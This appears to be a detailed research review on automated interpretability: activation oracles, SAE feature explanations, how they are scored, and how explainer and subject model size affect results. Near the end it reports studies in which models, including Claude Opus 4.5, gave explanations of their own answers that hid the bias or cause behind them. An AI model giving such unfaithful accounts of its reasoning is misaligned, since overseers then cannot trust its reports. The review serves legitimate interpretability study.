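Karvonen and colleagues tested all four oracles on PersonaQA. They fine-tuned each subject on invented facts about 100 people, such as their favourite food and sport, and shuffled the facts so that a person's name gave no clue to them. The subject was then given only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply the facts. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. Claude's oracle was right 35% of the time.

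The difference can't be attributed to size. Anthropic hasn't published Claude Haiku 3.5's parameter count, and Karvonen and colleagues trained its oracle differently. They updated all its parameters, replaced the activation instead of adding to it as the other oracles do, used a single middle layer, and changed the prompt format. Each subject model also learned the facts in its own fine-tuning run, and the oracle's performance depends on how well the subject learned them. The open models may not have learned them well, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues name both the training differences and how well the subjects learned the facts as possible reasons for Claude's lead.

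### Answering from reconstructed text

PersonaQA is designed to avoid a problem called text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so an oracle can rebuild that text and answer from it, scoring well without reporting anything about the model's internal state. This doesn't work on PersonaQA because the persona facts appear nowhere in the prompt.

Text inversion would also distort a comparison of explainer sizes. A larger oracle is probably better at guessing the surrounding text and reasoning about it, so its score could rise even if it extracted no more information from the activation. This is less of a problem for SAE features, because a feature's vector doesn't come from one particular text.

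Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make the shortcut less useful in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles. In one test, the oracle gets activations from identical tokens that followed different text, and it passes only if its answers differ accordingly.

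On AObench, where 0 is chance, a Qwen3-8B oracle trained with the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing one training set with the new questions raised the score to 0.310. Adding activations from five neighbouring layers, text written by the subject model itself, and a stronger insertion raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues did not train a larger oracle, so it is unknown whether a 70B oracle would gain as much from the new recipe.

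They also found two ways a test can mislead. First, Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. Someone comparing accuracy across sizes could mistake this bias for an inability to read activations. Second, scores depend on how many activations the oracle receives. When asked to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one token's activation and 2.10 with 50. Qwen3-8B reading the full text did about as well as an oracle with 20 tokens' activations.

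In an early trial, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks but gave it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would still help in auditing a different model, but a monitor would learn little from it beyond what it could learn by reading the text.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps here, as it does for explanations written from texts. On the secret-word task, an oracle answered correctly 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

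### Training without labels

Since Neuronpedia labels are often wrong, some researchers train explainers on a signal that needs no labels. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the text of its subject, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An encoder turns the subject's activation at each token into a list of 32,768 concepts and keeps only the 16 strongest. A decoder, a copy of the subject with a LoRA adapter, predicts the next words from those concepts alone. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so the encoder has to pick concepts that are useful for prediction.

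Huang and colleagues then described the concepts with the pipeline that Choi and colleagues had built for neurons, and measured simulation scores for 400 of the concepts. They trained versions on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens of web text. The scores rose with the amount of text but started to level off past about 100 million tokens.

The size of the explainer didn't cause this plateau, because it stayed the same throughout. The scores rose because the concepts became easier to describe, much as OpenAI's scores had risen when it searched for better directions in GPT-2 XL. The training objective is the most likely cause of the plateau. SAEs trained on the same text to rebuild activations, with 50 active features per token, kept improving and overtook the concept decoder, while SAEs trained to preserve the subject model's predictions levelled off as the concept decoder did. Keeping more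 than 16 concepts active didn't help the concept decoder in early experiments.

The decoder also answered questions about what the subject assumed about a user, such as their gender. From 36 million tokens on, it did about as well as a decoder of the same kind that saw the full activations. Huang and colleagues didn't try a decoder larger than the subject, which would again have needed a projection.

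Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, also need no labels. Like an SAE, they encode an activation and then reconstruct it, but the code is a passage of ordinary text. Bauer and colleagues expect this to be a better way to pre-train oracles than having them predict nearby words. They also report that the autoencoder method is sensitive to how strongly the vector is inserted, and that every Qwen3-8B oracle they trained with its way of inserting vectors did significantly worse, though they ran no formal comparison.

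## Tests against known answers, human judgement and interventions

Most of the scores described so far depend on a language model that predicts activations or writes test texts from an explanation, so a plateau in scores may come from that model rather than from the explainers. Some researchers have therefore tested explainers on artificial neurons whose meaning they chose in advance, or asked people to rate the explanations. Others have changed a feature and looked at what the subject model then wrote.

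### Artificial neurons and functions

Bills and colleagues wrote neuron puzzles, which are invented activation patterns with a known meaning. In one, the "neuron" responds only to historically wrong years. In another, it responds to words about stopping or preventing something, but only when they are negated, like the "don't stop" neuron.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 19 of these puzzles with five prompts. OpenAI's original prompt lists every token next to its activation. The team's "summary" prompt shows the plain text, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. The team scored each explanation by how similar its embedding was to that of the true answer, with a maximum of 1.

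With every prompt, GPT-4's answers were more similar to the correct explanations than the other model's, by 0.012 to 0.019. The best and worst prompts differed by only 0.010 for either model, so the choice of explainer mattered slightly more than the choice of prompt. But each average has a standard error of about 0.005, and similarity is a crude measure of whether an answer is right. For the puzzle about wrong years, GPT-4 with the original prompt answered "numerical representations of specific years in historical events", which is worded much like the correct explanation but omits the defining condition that the years are wrong.

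The paper's web page lists how often GPT-4, as the explainer, solved three of the puzzles. With the original prompt, GPT-4 solved one puzzle in all three attempts and never solved the two described above. With the summary prompt, it solved all three puzzles every time. These are selected examples, but they show that GPT-4 could find the right answer and missed it because of how the original prompt presented the activations. Someone who tested only the original prompt might have concluded that the puzzles needed a larger model.

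In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023), Singh, Hsu and colleagues built 54 artificial modules that each turn a text into a number. Each module has a hidden key phrase, such as "sports news" or "sarcasm", and gives higher numbers to texts whose embeddings are closer to the phrase's embedding. To explain a module, the team ran it on all three-word sequences in a body of text and showed GPT-3 a sample of those with the highest values. GPT-3 wrote five candidate explanations and, for each one, sentences that fitted it and sentences that did not. The team kept the candidate with the largest difference between the module's average values for the two sets.

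This method recovered 88% of the hidden phrases, and 75% without the selection step. The team checked the answers by hand with the help of keyword lists, some of which are generous. For example, the list for a module built on pro-life texts includes the bare word "abortion". The test is therefore better at showing whether an explainer finds the general subject than whether it finds the exact boundary.

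Singh and colleagues also compared four OpenAI models as explainers and found that the similarity between the explanation and the true phrase generally rose with model size. They used the best match among the five candidates, so the selection step could not affect the comparison. But when they replaced GPT-3 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the explainer, accuracy was 87%, within the margin of error of GPT-3's 88%. Taking the explainer's three-word sequences from an unrelated body of text had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 67%.

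*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test with more than 2,000 functions. Some take numbers, some rearrange strings of letters, and some respond to a concept such as road transport. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception the explainer has to discover. The explainer could run its own experiments on a function, work from ten fixed examples, or do both.

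For number and string functions, the explainer wrote code, which the team tested against the real function. For string functions and the other types, it wrote a description, which a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model used to pick the matching example out of three, so the chance success rate is 0.33. The table gives the success rates.

| Test | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
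| Number functions, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| String functions, code | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| String functions, description | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Concepts, own experiments | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts, fixed examples | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Concepts, both | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relations, own experiments | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Relations, fixed examples | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
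| Relations, both | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The two Llamas are the only pair that differ mainly in size, and they score almost the same. One reason is that both often made up a function's output instead of running it. So when the explainer had to experiment, the test measured tool use as well as explanation. In the rows with fixed examples, which are closest to the usual pipeline, the 70B Llama scores 0.07 higher than the smaller one on concepts and no higher on relations.

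GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on every row, but the margin varies widely. On concepts with both kinds of evidence, the two are nearly level, and a study that used only this test would have reported a plateau. On relations with the same evidence, GPT-4 leads by 0.24. On number functions, where no model judges the answer, it succeeds almost three times as often. A plateau on one test may therefore mean only that the test is too easy to separate the explainers. However, the gaps between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reflect general capability, not a known difference in size, and all of these explainers date from 2023.

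### Human ratings

Lee and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors rate explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from 1 to 5. The raters could see the neurons' activations but did not know which prompt had produced which explanation. The table compares their ratings with simulation scores for neurons chosen in the same way, all of which had earlier scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data.

| Prompt | Simulation: GPT-3.5 | Simulation: GPT-4 | Human rating: GPT-3.5 | Human rating: GPT-4 |
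|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 0.228 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.293 | 0.225 | 4.31 | 4.40 |

With the original prompt, people rated GPT-4's explanations 0.88 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5's simulation scores were slightly higher. For one neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" with the original prompt, which raters scored 1.4. With the summary prompt, it wrote "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'", which they scored 4.8.

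With the summary prompt, people rated the two explainers nearly equally, but GPT-3.5 got much higher simulation scores. The simulator was a version of GPT-3.5, so it may have worked better with explanations in GPT-3.5's wording.

The human ratings are also an imperfect comparison of explainers. Raters saw five explanations at a time, all by the same explainer, and may have graded each one relative to the others. Averages above 4.3 on a five-point scale leave little room for a better explainer to stand out. Still, the ratings show that a stronger model's advantage can be large with one prompt and close to zero with another.

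Paulo and colleagues tested how well their automatic scores agree with human judgement. People read an explanation next to a text and chose one of four options, from "not related" to a full description of the activating tokens. The team averaged these ratings over at least five texts for each of 81 explanations, then used Spearman correlation to compare how the ratings and the automatic scores ranked the explanations.

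| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for a correlation of 0.69, and roughly 0.44 to 0.72 for a correlation of 0.60. The top three scores are therefore too close to rank, but all three clearly agree with people better than the other two do. This weakens the evidence from the embedding score, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet furthest ahead of the 70B Llama.

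The correlations have two limitations for comparing explainers. First, the rating scale has no option for an explanation that is too broad, so a rater could fairly give the top rating to "the word stop" next to a text containing "don't stop". Second, the 81 explanations describe features that vary greatly in how easy they are to explain. A score can rank easy features above hard ones and still fail to rank two explanations of the same feature correctly, and comparing explainers requires the second kind of ranking. Paulo and colleagues did not report human ratings separately for each explainer.

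A more recent experiment suggests that careful explanations can get low automatic scores. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe how interpretability researchers explained 27 features of Gemma 2 2B by testing prompts and amplifying the features. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored their explanations and also wrote competing ones with Delphi, the software released by Paulo's team. The human explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's.

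Delphi's explanation of one feature was just "so far", which scored 97.5%. The human explanation added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think qualifications like these confuse the scorer. However, they judged the human explanations better by criteria they wrote themselves, and the scorer may have given its own wording higher scores. Still, if larger explainers tend to add such qualifications, their scores could fall as their explanations improve.

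### High scores on new texts and under intervention

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's study, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that the explanation covers and put them in sentences, and the team recorded whether the neuron activated. The team also collected texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them.

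On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 explanations, simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. All 300 had high simulation scores, which would weaken any correlation, but there was evidently little reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

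The team also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way the explanations imply. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They replaced some neurons' activations with those from a prompt about another country and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. If GPT-4's explanations correctly identify neurons that represent locations, replacing those neurons should change the answer more often than replacing randomly chosen ones.

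On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did no better than random ones. The only exception was the neurons GPT-4 had linked to numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much larger effects, and finding them requires no explanation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the relevant neurons existed, but GPT-4's explanations did not lead the researchers to them.

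Huang and colleagues tested only GPT-4's explanations, so a larger explainer might have done better. But they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, and concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong thing to explain. If so, the explainer's size would make little difference to the causal test.

### Features that are easier to explain by their effects

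Bills and colleagues warned that their method describes only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that activates on full stops could be helping the model write a capital letter next or count sentences. The activating texts would look the same in both cases, so an explainer of any size would have to guess.

Paulo and colleagues use the term output feature for one that causes a change in the model's writing that is easy to describe. Their intervention score measures how well an explanation $z$ describes that change:

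$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $g$ is the text the subject model normally writes from it, and $i$ is the text it writes when researchers change the feature. A scorer model reads each text and assigns a probability to the explanation. Suppose the explanation is "words related to reputation", and its log probability is −20 after the normal text and −14 after the changed text. The score for that prompt is 6, so the intervention made the explanation about 400 times as probable.

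A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to explain, because it can force the model to repeat the same text. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions at a fixed strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. At equal strength, SAE features in Gemma 2 9B had higher intervention scores than random features, and explanations written for the SAE features scored higher than explanations assigned at random.

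Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that are hard to recognise from their activating texts are, on average, somewhat easier to describe by their effects.

Paulo and colleagues argue that explaining output features from their effects, rather than their inputs, matters more as subject models improve. An explainer given the inputs has to work out roughly what the subject model computed before the feature became active, while one given the effects only has to find a pattern in the output. If they are right, a small explainer given the effects could match or beat a large one given only activating texts.

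Their comparison of explainer sizes did not include intervention scores, so it doesn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Puri and colleagues, whose faithfulness scores hardly rose once the explainer had 8 billion parameters. That early plateau would make sense if the explainers had little evidence about the features' effects.

### Failures that a larger explainer could fix

Parkhamchuk and Payne also checked the explanations that Claude Haiku 4.5, using Delphi, wrote in a single attempt for the first 50 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven did not fit the feature's range of activations, usually because they were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described inputs when the feature seemed to be an output feature. Two were factually wrong, and three were too long or unclear.

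A better model would most likely improve on the two wrong explanations. In one, Haiku described a feature as responding to "short substrings", when it responded to tokens ending in "u". Such patterns are hard for language models to detect because they read tokens rather than letters, but a more capable model might detect them more often.

A larger model would probably help less with the three unclear explanations. One used 89 words to list days and time ranges, when 14 words about event announcements would have been enough. Haiku had found the pattern but described it badly, so a better prompt or a word limit might fix the problem.

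The seven output features are harder to classify. Delphi does not show the explainer which tokens a feature makes more likely, and Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this the missing evidence. But Delphi's excerpts often include the tokens after the activating one, so a strong explainer could notice, for example, that the next words all relate to reputation and infer the feature's role. Such an explanation may not score well on the usual metrics, though. For one output feature, a human's explanation that it anticipates words related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

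The remaining seven failures could come from the explanation or from the feature itself. If a feature activates on only half of all mentions of watermelon, a test might mark the explanation "mentions of watermelon" as too broad, even though there may be no better one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two cases by testing the feature without an explanation. They give 15 texts that activate the feature to GPT-4.1-mini and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

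Most of the features tested in an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, had high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but by these figures only 6% do.

Tian and colleagues checked that the generated texts were fair tests. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, and rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate the feature. When an indistinguishable text fails to activate the feature, the feature is the cause. If a feature's sensitivity is 0.5, texts generated from even a perfect explanation will activate it only about half the time, whichever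 model wrote the explanation.

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity across seven SAE designs. Lower sensitivity reduces the highest score an explainer can get on tests that use newly generated texts, and may be another reason GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained so little over GPT-4o-mini on the 131,000-feature SAEs in He and colleagues' comparison. The true share of insensitive features may be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that did not activate reliably on shortened excerpts. This excluded 79% of features in SAEs with a million features.

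With their method, GPT-4.1-mini wrote test texts comparable to those of the full GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version, struggled. Models larger than GPT-4.1-mini therefore seem to be little better at recognising a pattern in 15 examples and continuing it, at least for features simple enough to pass the filter.

Putting the pattern into words may be harder. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added an automatically written description of the feature to the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think some of the descriptions were too general. The descriptions evidently left out information that was in the examples, so a better explainer could improve on them, but Tian and colleagues did not compare descriptions from different explainers.

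## Studies in which the explained model also grows

In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 explained a model with, by outside estimates, about a thousandth as many parameters. OpenAI eventually wants to explain its largest models, and no explainer is a thousand times larger than those. Researchers who switch to a newer subject model usually switch to a newer explainer too, so the effect of one change can hide the effect of the other. Suppose a better explainer raises the average score by 0.06, but the new subject's features are harder to explain and lower it by 0.10. A team that made both changes would see the score fall by 0.04 and might wrongly conclude that the better explainer didn't help.

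People disagree about whether larger subject models are harder to explain. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum discussion of OpenAI's results, one commenter agreed that an explainer must be capable enough to be useful, but saw no obvious reason why a larger subject should require a more capable one. A larger subject has more neurons, but each could be as easy to explain as one in a smaller model. Paulo and colleagues expect the opposite for features described by their inputs.

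### Scores fall as the subject grows

Bills and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the explained model grew. Atkinson and Feucht summarize the result by writing that scores "plummet" as that model grows. OpenAI wrote that its technique works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Neither account gives a figure for the drop.

Scores did fall with a neuron's depth in the model. But depth would lower a larger model's average only if difficulty depends on the number of layers before a neuron. Most neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, have more layers before them than any neuron in GPT-2 Small, which has 12. If difficulty instead depended on the fraction of layers before a neuron, small and large models would have the same share of hard neurons.

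Depth seems to matter less for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and found the lowest fuzzing and detection scores in the earliest layers, with little change after the first few. By contrast, Atkinson and Feucht report that Singh and colleagues' explanations of features in BERT, an older Google model, scored worse in later layers. Those features came from a forerunner of SAEs. Singh's team scored explanations on newly written texts, so the difference may come from the test rather than the features.

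None of the SAE studies described so far repeats the subject-size experiment while keeping the explainer, scorer and SAE width fixed. He and colleagues come closest. Their scores were mostly lower on Gemma 2 27B than on Gemma 2 9B, but the SAEs also differed in width. A forum post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compares SAE features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B. In both models, the most specialised features responded to syntax more than to meaning, which suggests that an explainer would face a similar task in each. The post covers only these two models, and its author is only moderately confident that the findings apply to others.

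### Neurons, features and the width of the SAE

Scores also depend on which of the subject model's units researchers choose to explain. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score neurons and SAE features from the same two subject models. Because many neurons are active at once, they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most strongly activated at a token. The figures are medians.

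| Units explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on neuron layers with 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
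| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explaining features instead of neurons raised the fuzzing score by 0.14 for Gemma and 0.26 for Llama, comparing the better neuron result with the widest residual-stream SAE. Replacing an 8B explainer with a 70B one raised it by 0.06. A 70B explainer does no better on Llama's neurons than on the features of an untrained SAE, so the fall in scores that Bills and colleagues saw on neurons may be weak evidence of how hard a larger model's concepts are to describe.

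Widening Gemma's SAE from 16,000 to 131,000 features adds 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection, and the detection gain is the same as that from the larger explainer. But the tested features may not represent the two SAEs equally well. The share of rarely active features was about three times as high in the wider SAE, and the rarest don't have the 100 activating texts that the test needs. The non-activating texts were also chosen at random, which makes them easier to tell apart from texts that activate a narrow feature. Puri and colleagues and Tian and colleagues used other tests and found drawbacks to wider SAEs.

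The best Llama SAE beats the best Gemma SAE by 0.05 on fuzzing, although the two explained models are nearly the same size. Paulo and colleagues trained the Llama SAEs on the same text collection they used for the test, which may have helped. A trend of only about 0.05 across explained models of different sizes would therefore be hard to trust unless the models also had comparable SAEs and test texts.

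### Which neurons get easier to explain

Average explanation quality across all neurons can fall even while some neurons become easier to explain. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran the same 10 million tokens through two language models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They called a pair "Rosetta neurons" when each neuron was the other's closest match.

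In language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law in the total number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha \approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

Since $\alpha$ is below 1, the number of Rosetta neurons grows with model size, but their share of all neurons shrinks. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With $\alpha=0.6$, the largest would have about ten times as many Rosetta neurons as the smallest, but their share would be about a fifth as large. Untrained networks showed no such trend, so the matching procedure alone did not create it.

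Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of competition for neurons. They rank concepts by importance, with the $r$-th concept having importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, and give the network a fixed budget per neuron for keeping concepts separate. The best way to spend the budget captures concept $r$ with a cleanness of

$$s(r)=\max\!\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1,\;0\right],\qquad r_0\propto N^{1/\beta}$$

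Concepts ranked beyond $r_0$ get no clean neuron and remain mixed together. As the network grows, $r_0$ increases and the concepts already ranked within it become cleaner, but the number of clean concepts grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The team has not derived the model from how networks are trained.

Measurements agree with the model's prediction that Rosetta neurons become more selective with size while the rest stay mixed. In the Pythia family of open language models, the average Rosetta neuron's effect on the output became concentrated on fewer words as the models grew, while other neurons showed almost no concentration at any size. These measurements don't use explanation scores, but they are consistent with the 2023 result. A random sample of neurons from a larger subject model would contain a smaller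 share that are easy to explain, so its average score would probably fall. A sample of only the clearest neurons might score higher.

Dravid and colleagues used the activations of a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript from a mixed collection of code, with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect). A non-Rosetta neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, because it also responds to other web programming. An explainer could describe both neurons as "JavaScript code", but the description would be accurate only for the first.

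Larger Pythia models also have more Rosetta neurons that respond to code and mathematics, although all sizes were trained on the same data. A small explainer that knows little about these fields might fall further behind a large one as the explained model grows, but Dravid and colleagues didn't test explainers.

Other work also finds that model size affects neurons unevenly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), researchers trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from a few neurons at a time. Larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, but concepts followed several patterns as the models grew. For image models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no effect of model or dataset size on interpretability in experiments with people. Average interpretability could stay flat like this if a small group of units became clearer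 while the rest became less clear.

### Features that respond to a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted SAE features that respond to one word and its variants. To qualify, the gap between a feature's strongest activation and the next had to be at least 30% of the strongest, and the same word had to fill at least 60% of the top 20 places. Such features are easy to describe, because naming the word is usually enough. In GPT-2 Small, 64% of the Neuronpedia explanations of these features contain the word, compared with 8% for other features.

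Cho and colleagues count single-token features as 1.48% of features in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. If easy features become rarer as the subject model grows, the remaining mix is harder to explain. But single-token features are too rare to change the average score much by themselves. Even if each one scored 0.25 higher than other features, a fall from 1.48% to 0.14% would lower the average by only about 0.003.

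The trend is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues fit no curve to it because they have only three models, and the GPT-2 figure may not be comparable with the other two. They divided the 364 single-token features found across all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small by the number of features in one layer, which they describe as their general method. As a share of all 294,912 features, the figure is 0.12%. But Gemma 2 2B's figure is 0.50% for its first layer alone and 0.47% overall. The overall figure could not be the lower of the two if it added up the layers in the same way. If the Gemma figures are averages across layers, GPT-2 Small has about the same share as Gemma 2 9B and the trend disappears.

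The comparison between the two Gemma models is safer, and Cho and colleagues call it the cleanest, because the models share a developer, a tokenizer and a type of SAE. Even so, how the SAEs are made can matter more than model size. By this count, Gemma 2 9B's SAEs have 46 times as many single-token features as Llama 3.1 8B's SAEs, which a different team trained. Part of that gap arises because the count depends on activation patterns, which changed when the Llama SAEs were converted to another format. When Cho and colleagues looked at the features' vectors instead, they found 2,872 candidate single-token features across Llama's 32 layers.

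### Models that explain their own decisions

When a model explains its own answers, the explainer and the explained model are the same, so they grow together. The model is given no example texts and, unlike trained explainers that read activations, none of its internal vectors. Researchers ask it why it gave an answer, then test whether the explanation fits its behaviour. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. To estimate actual influence, the method uses another language model to change one concept at a time in the question and a statistical model to calculate the effect on the answer. On a test of social bias, some explanations hid the bias that had influenced the answer.

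If larger models explain their own decisions more faithfully, they may be better at putting causes into words, which explaining a feature also requires. But the decisions also change with model size, and a larger model's answers may depend on more ordinary reasons, which are easier to state correctly. A larger model can also score well by giving the reasons that usually lead to such an answer, without any knowledge of its own workings, whereas an explainer that describes a feature in another model has to find the pattern in the evidence. To separate these effects, researchers could have models of several sizes explain each other's decisions as well as their own.

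Early results on size were mixed. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four versions of the text classifier DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million parameters. LIME is an outside method, so its explanations are not the model's own account. It changes the input, measures how the prediction changes, and gives each word an importance. The overlap between the words LIME rated important and the words people had highlighted stayed flat on a set of commonsense questions (0.23 for both the smallest and largest models) and fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26, on a set of sentence pairs.

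Removing LIME's top words changed the largest model's predictions the most on all three datasets, which suggests the explanations became more faithful with size. With only 100 examples per dataset, though, only the rise on the commonsense questions, from 0.30 to 0.39, is clearly larger than chance. The overlap between LIME's top words and the words people chose stayed flat, which Heyen and colleagues think shows some mismatch between LIME's explanations and the models' decision process. A larger model could also be more accurate while relying on different words from the ones people notice.

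Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared three sizes of Llama 2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each model wrote out its reasoning. The team then measured how often a harmless rewording changed the answer, how often the reasoning failed to reflect a decisive change to the question, how often a mistake planted in the reasoning changed the answer, and how much the reasoning helped a small student model learn the task.

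| Model | Answer changes after rewording (lower is better) | Reasoning ignores a decisive change (lower is better) | Answer changes after planted mistake (higher is better) | Help to student model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 | 7.81 | 70.62 | 15.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.10 | 4.38 | 69.62 | 6.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.20 | 3.81 | 61.24 | 16.97 |

The 13B model did worst on two of the four tests, while the 70B model did best on three and worst on the fourth. The planted-mistake test may give stronger models lower scores because they can notice the mistake or reach the right answer without the reasoning. Each model also judged ten pieces of its own reasoning and chose the best, so part of the 70B model's advantage may come from better judging. The 7B model with this selection method did better than the 70B model with other prompts.

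Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare many more models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help another model predict its behaviour on related questions. Explanations from the main models tested corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictor's mistakes. Scores rose steadily with parameter count across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise across the Gemma 3 models, but closed models showed no clear trend. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. In one dilemma involving pedestrians, a model changed its choice when the pedestrians' genders were swapped, contrary to its own explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

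The same paper summarises earlier studies with conflicting results, including Matton's, which found that faithfulness declined with model size. The largest of them, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models gave more faithful explanations. Explanation length complicates such comparisons because longer explanations mention more words, both those that influenced the answer and those that did not. Models without instruction training were especially sensitive to the length of the example explanations in their prompts.

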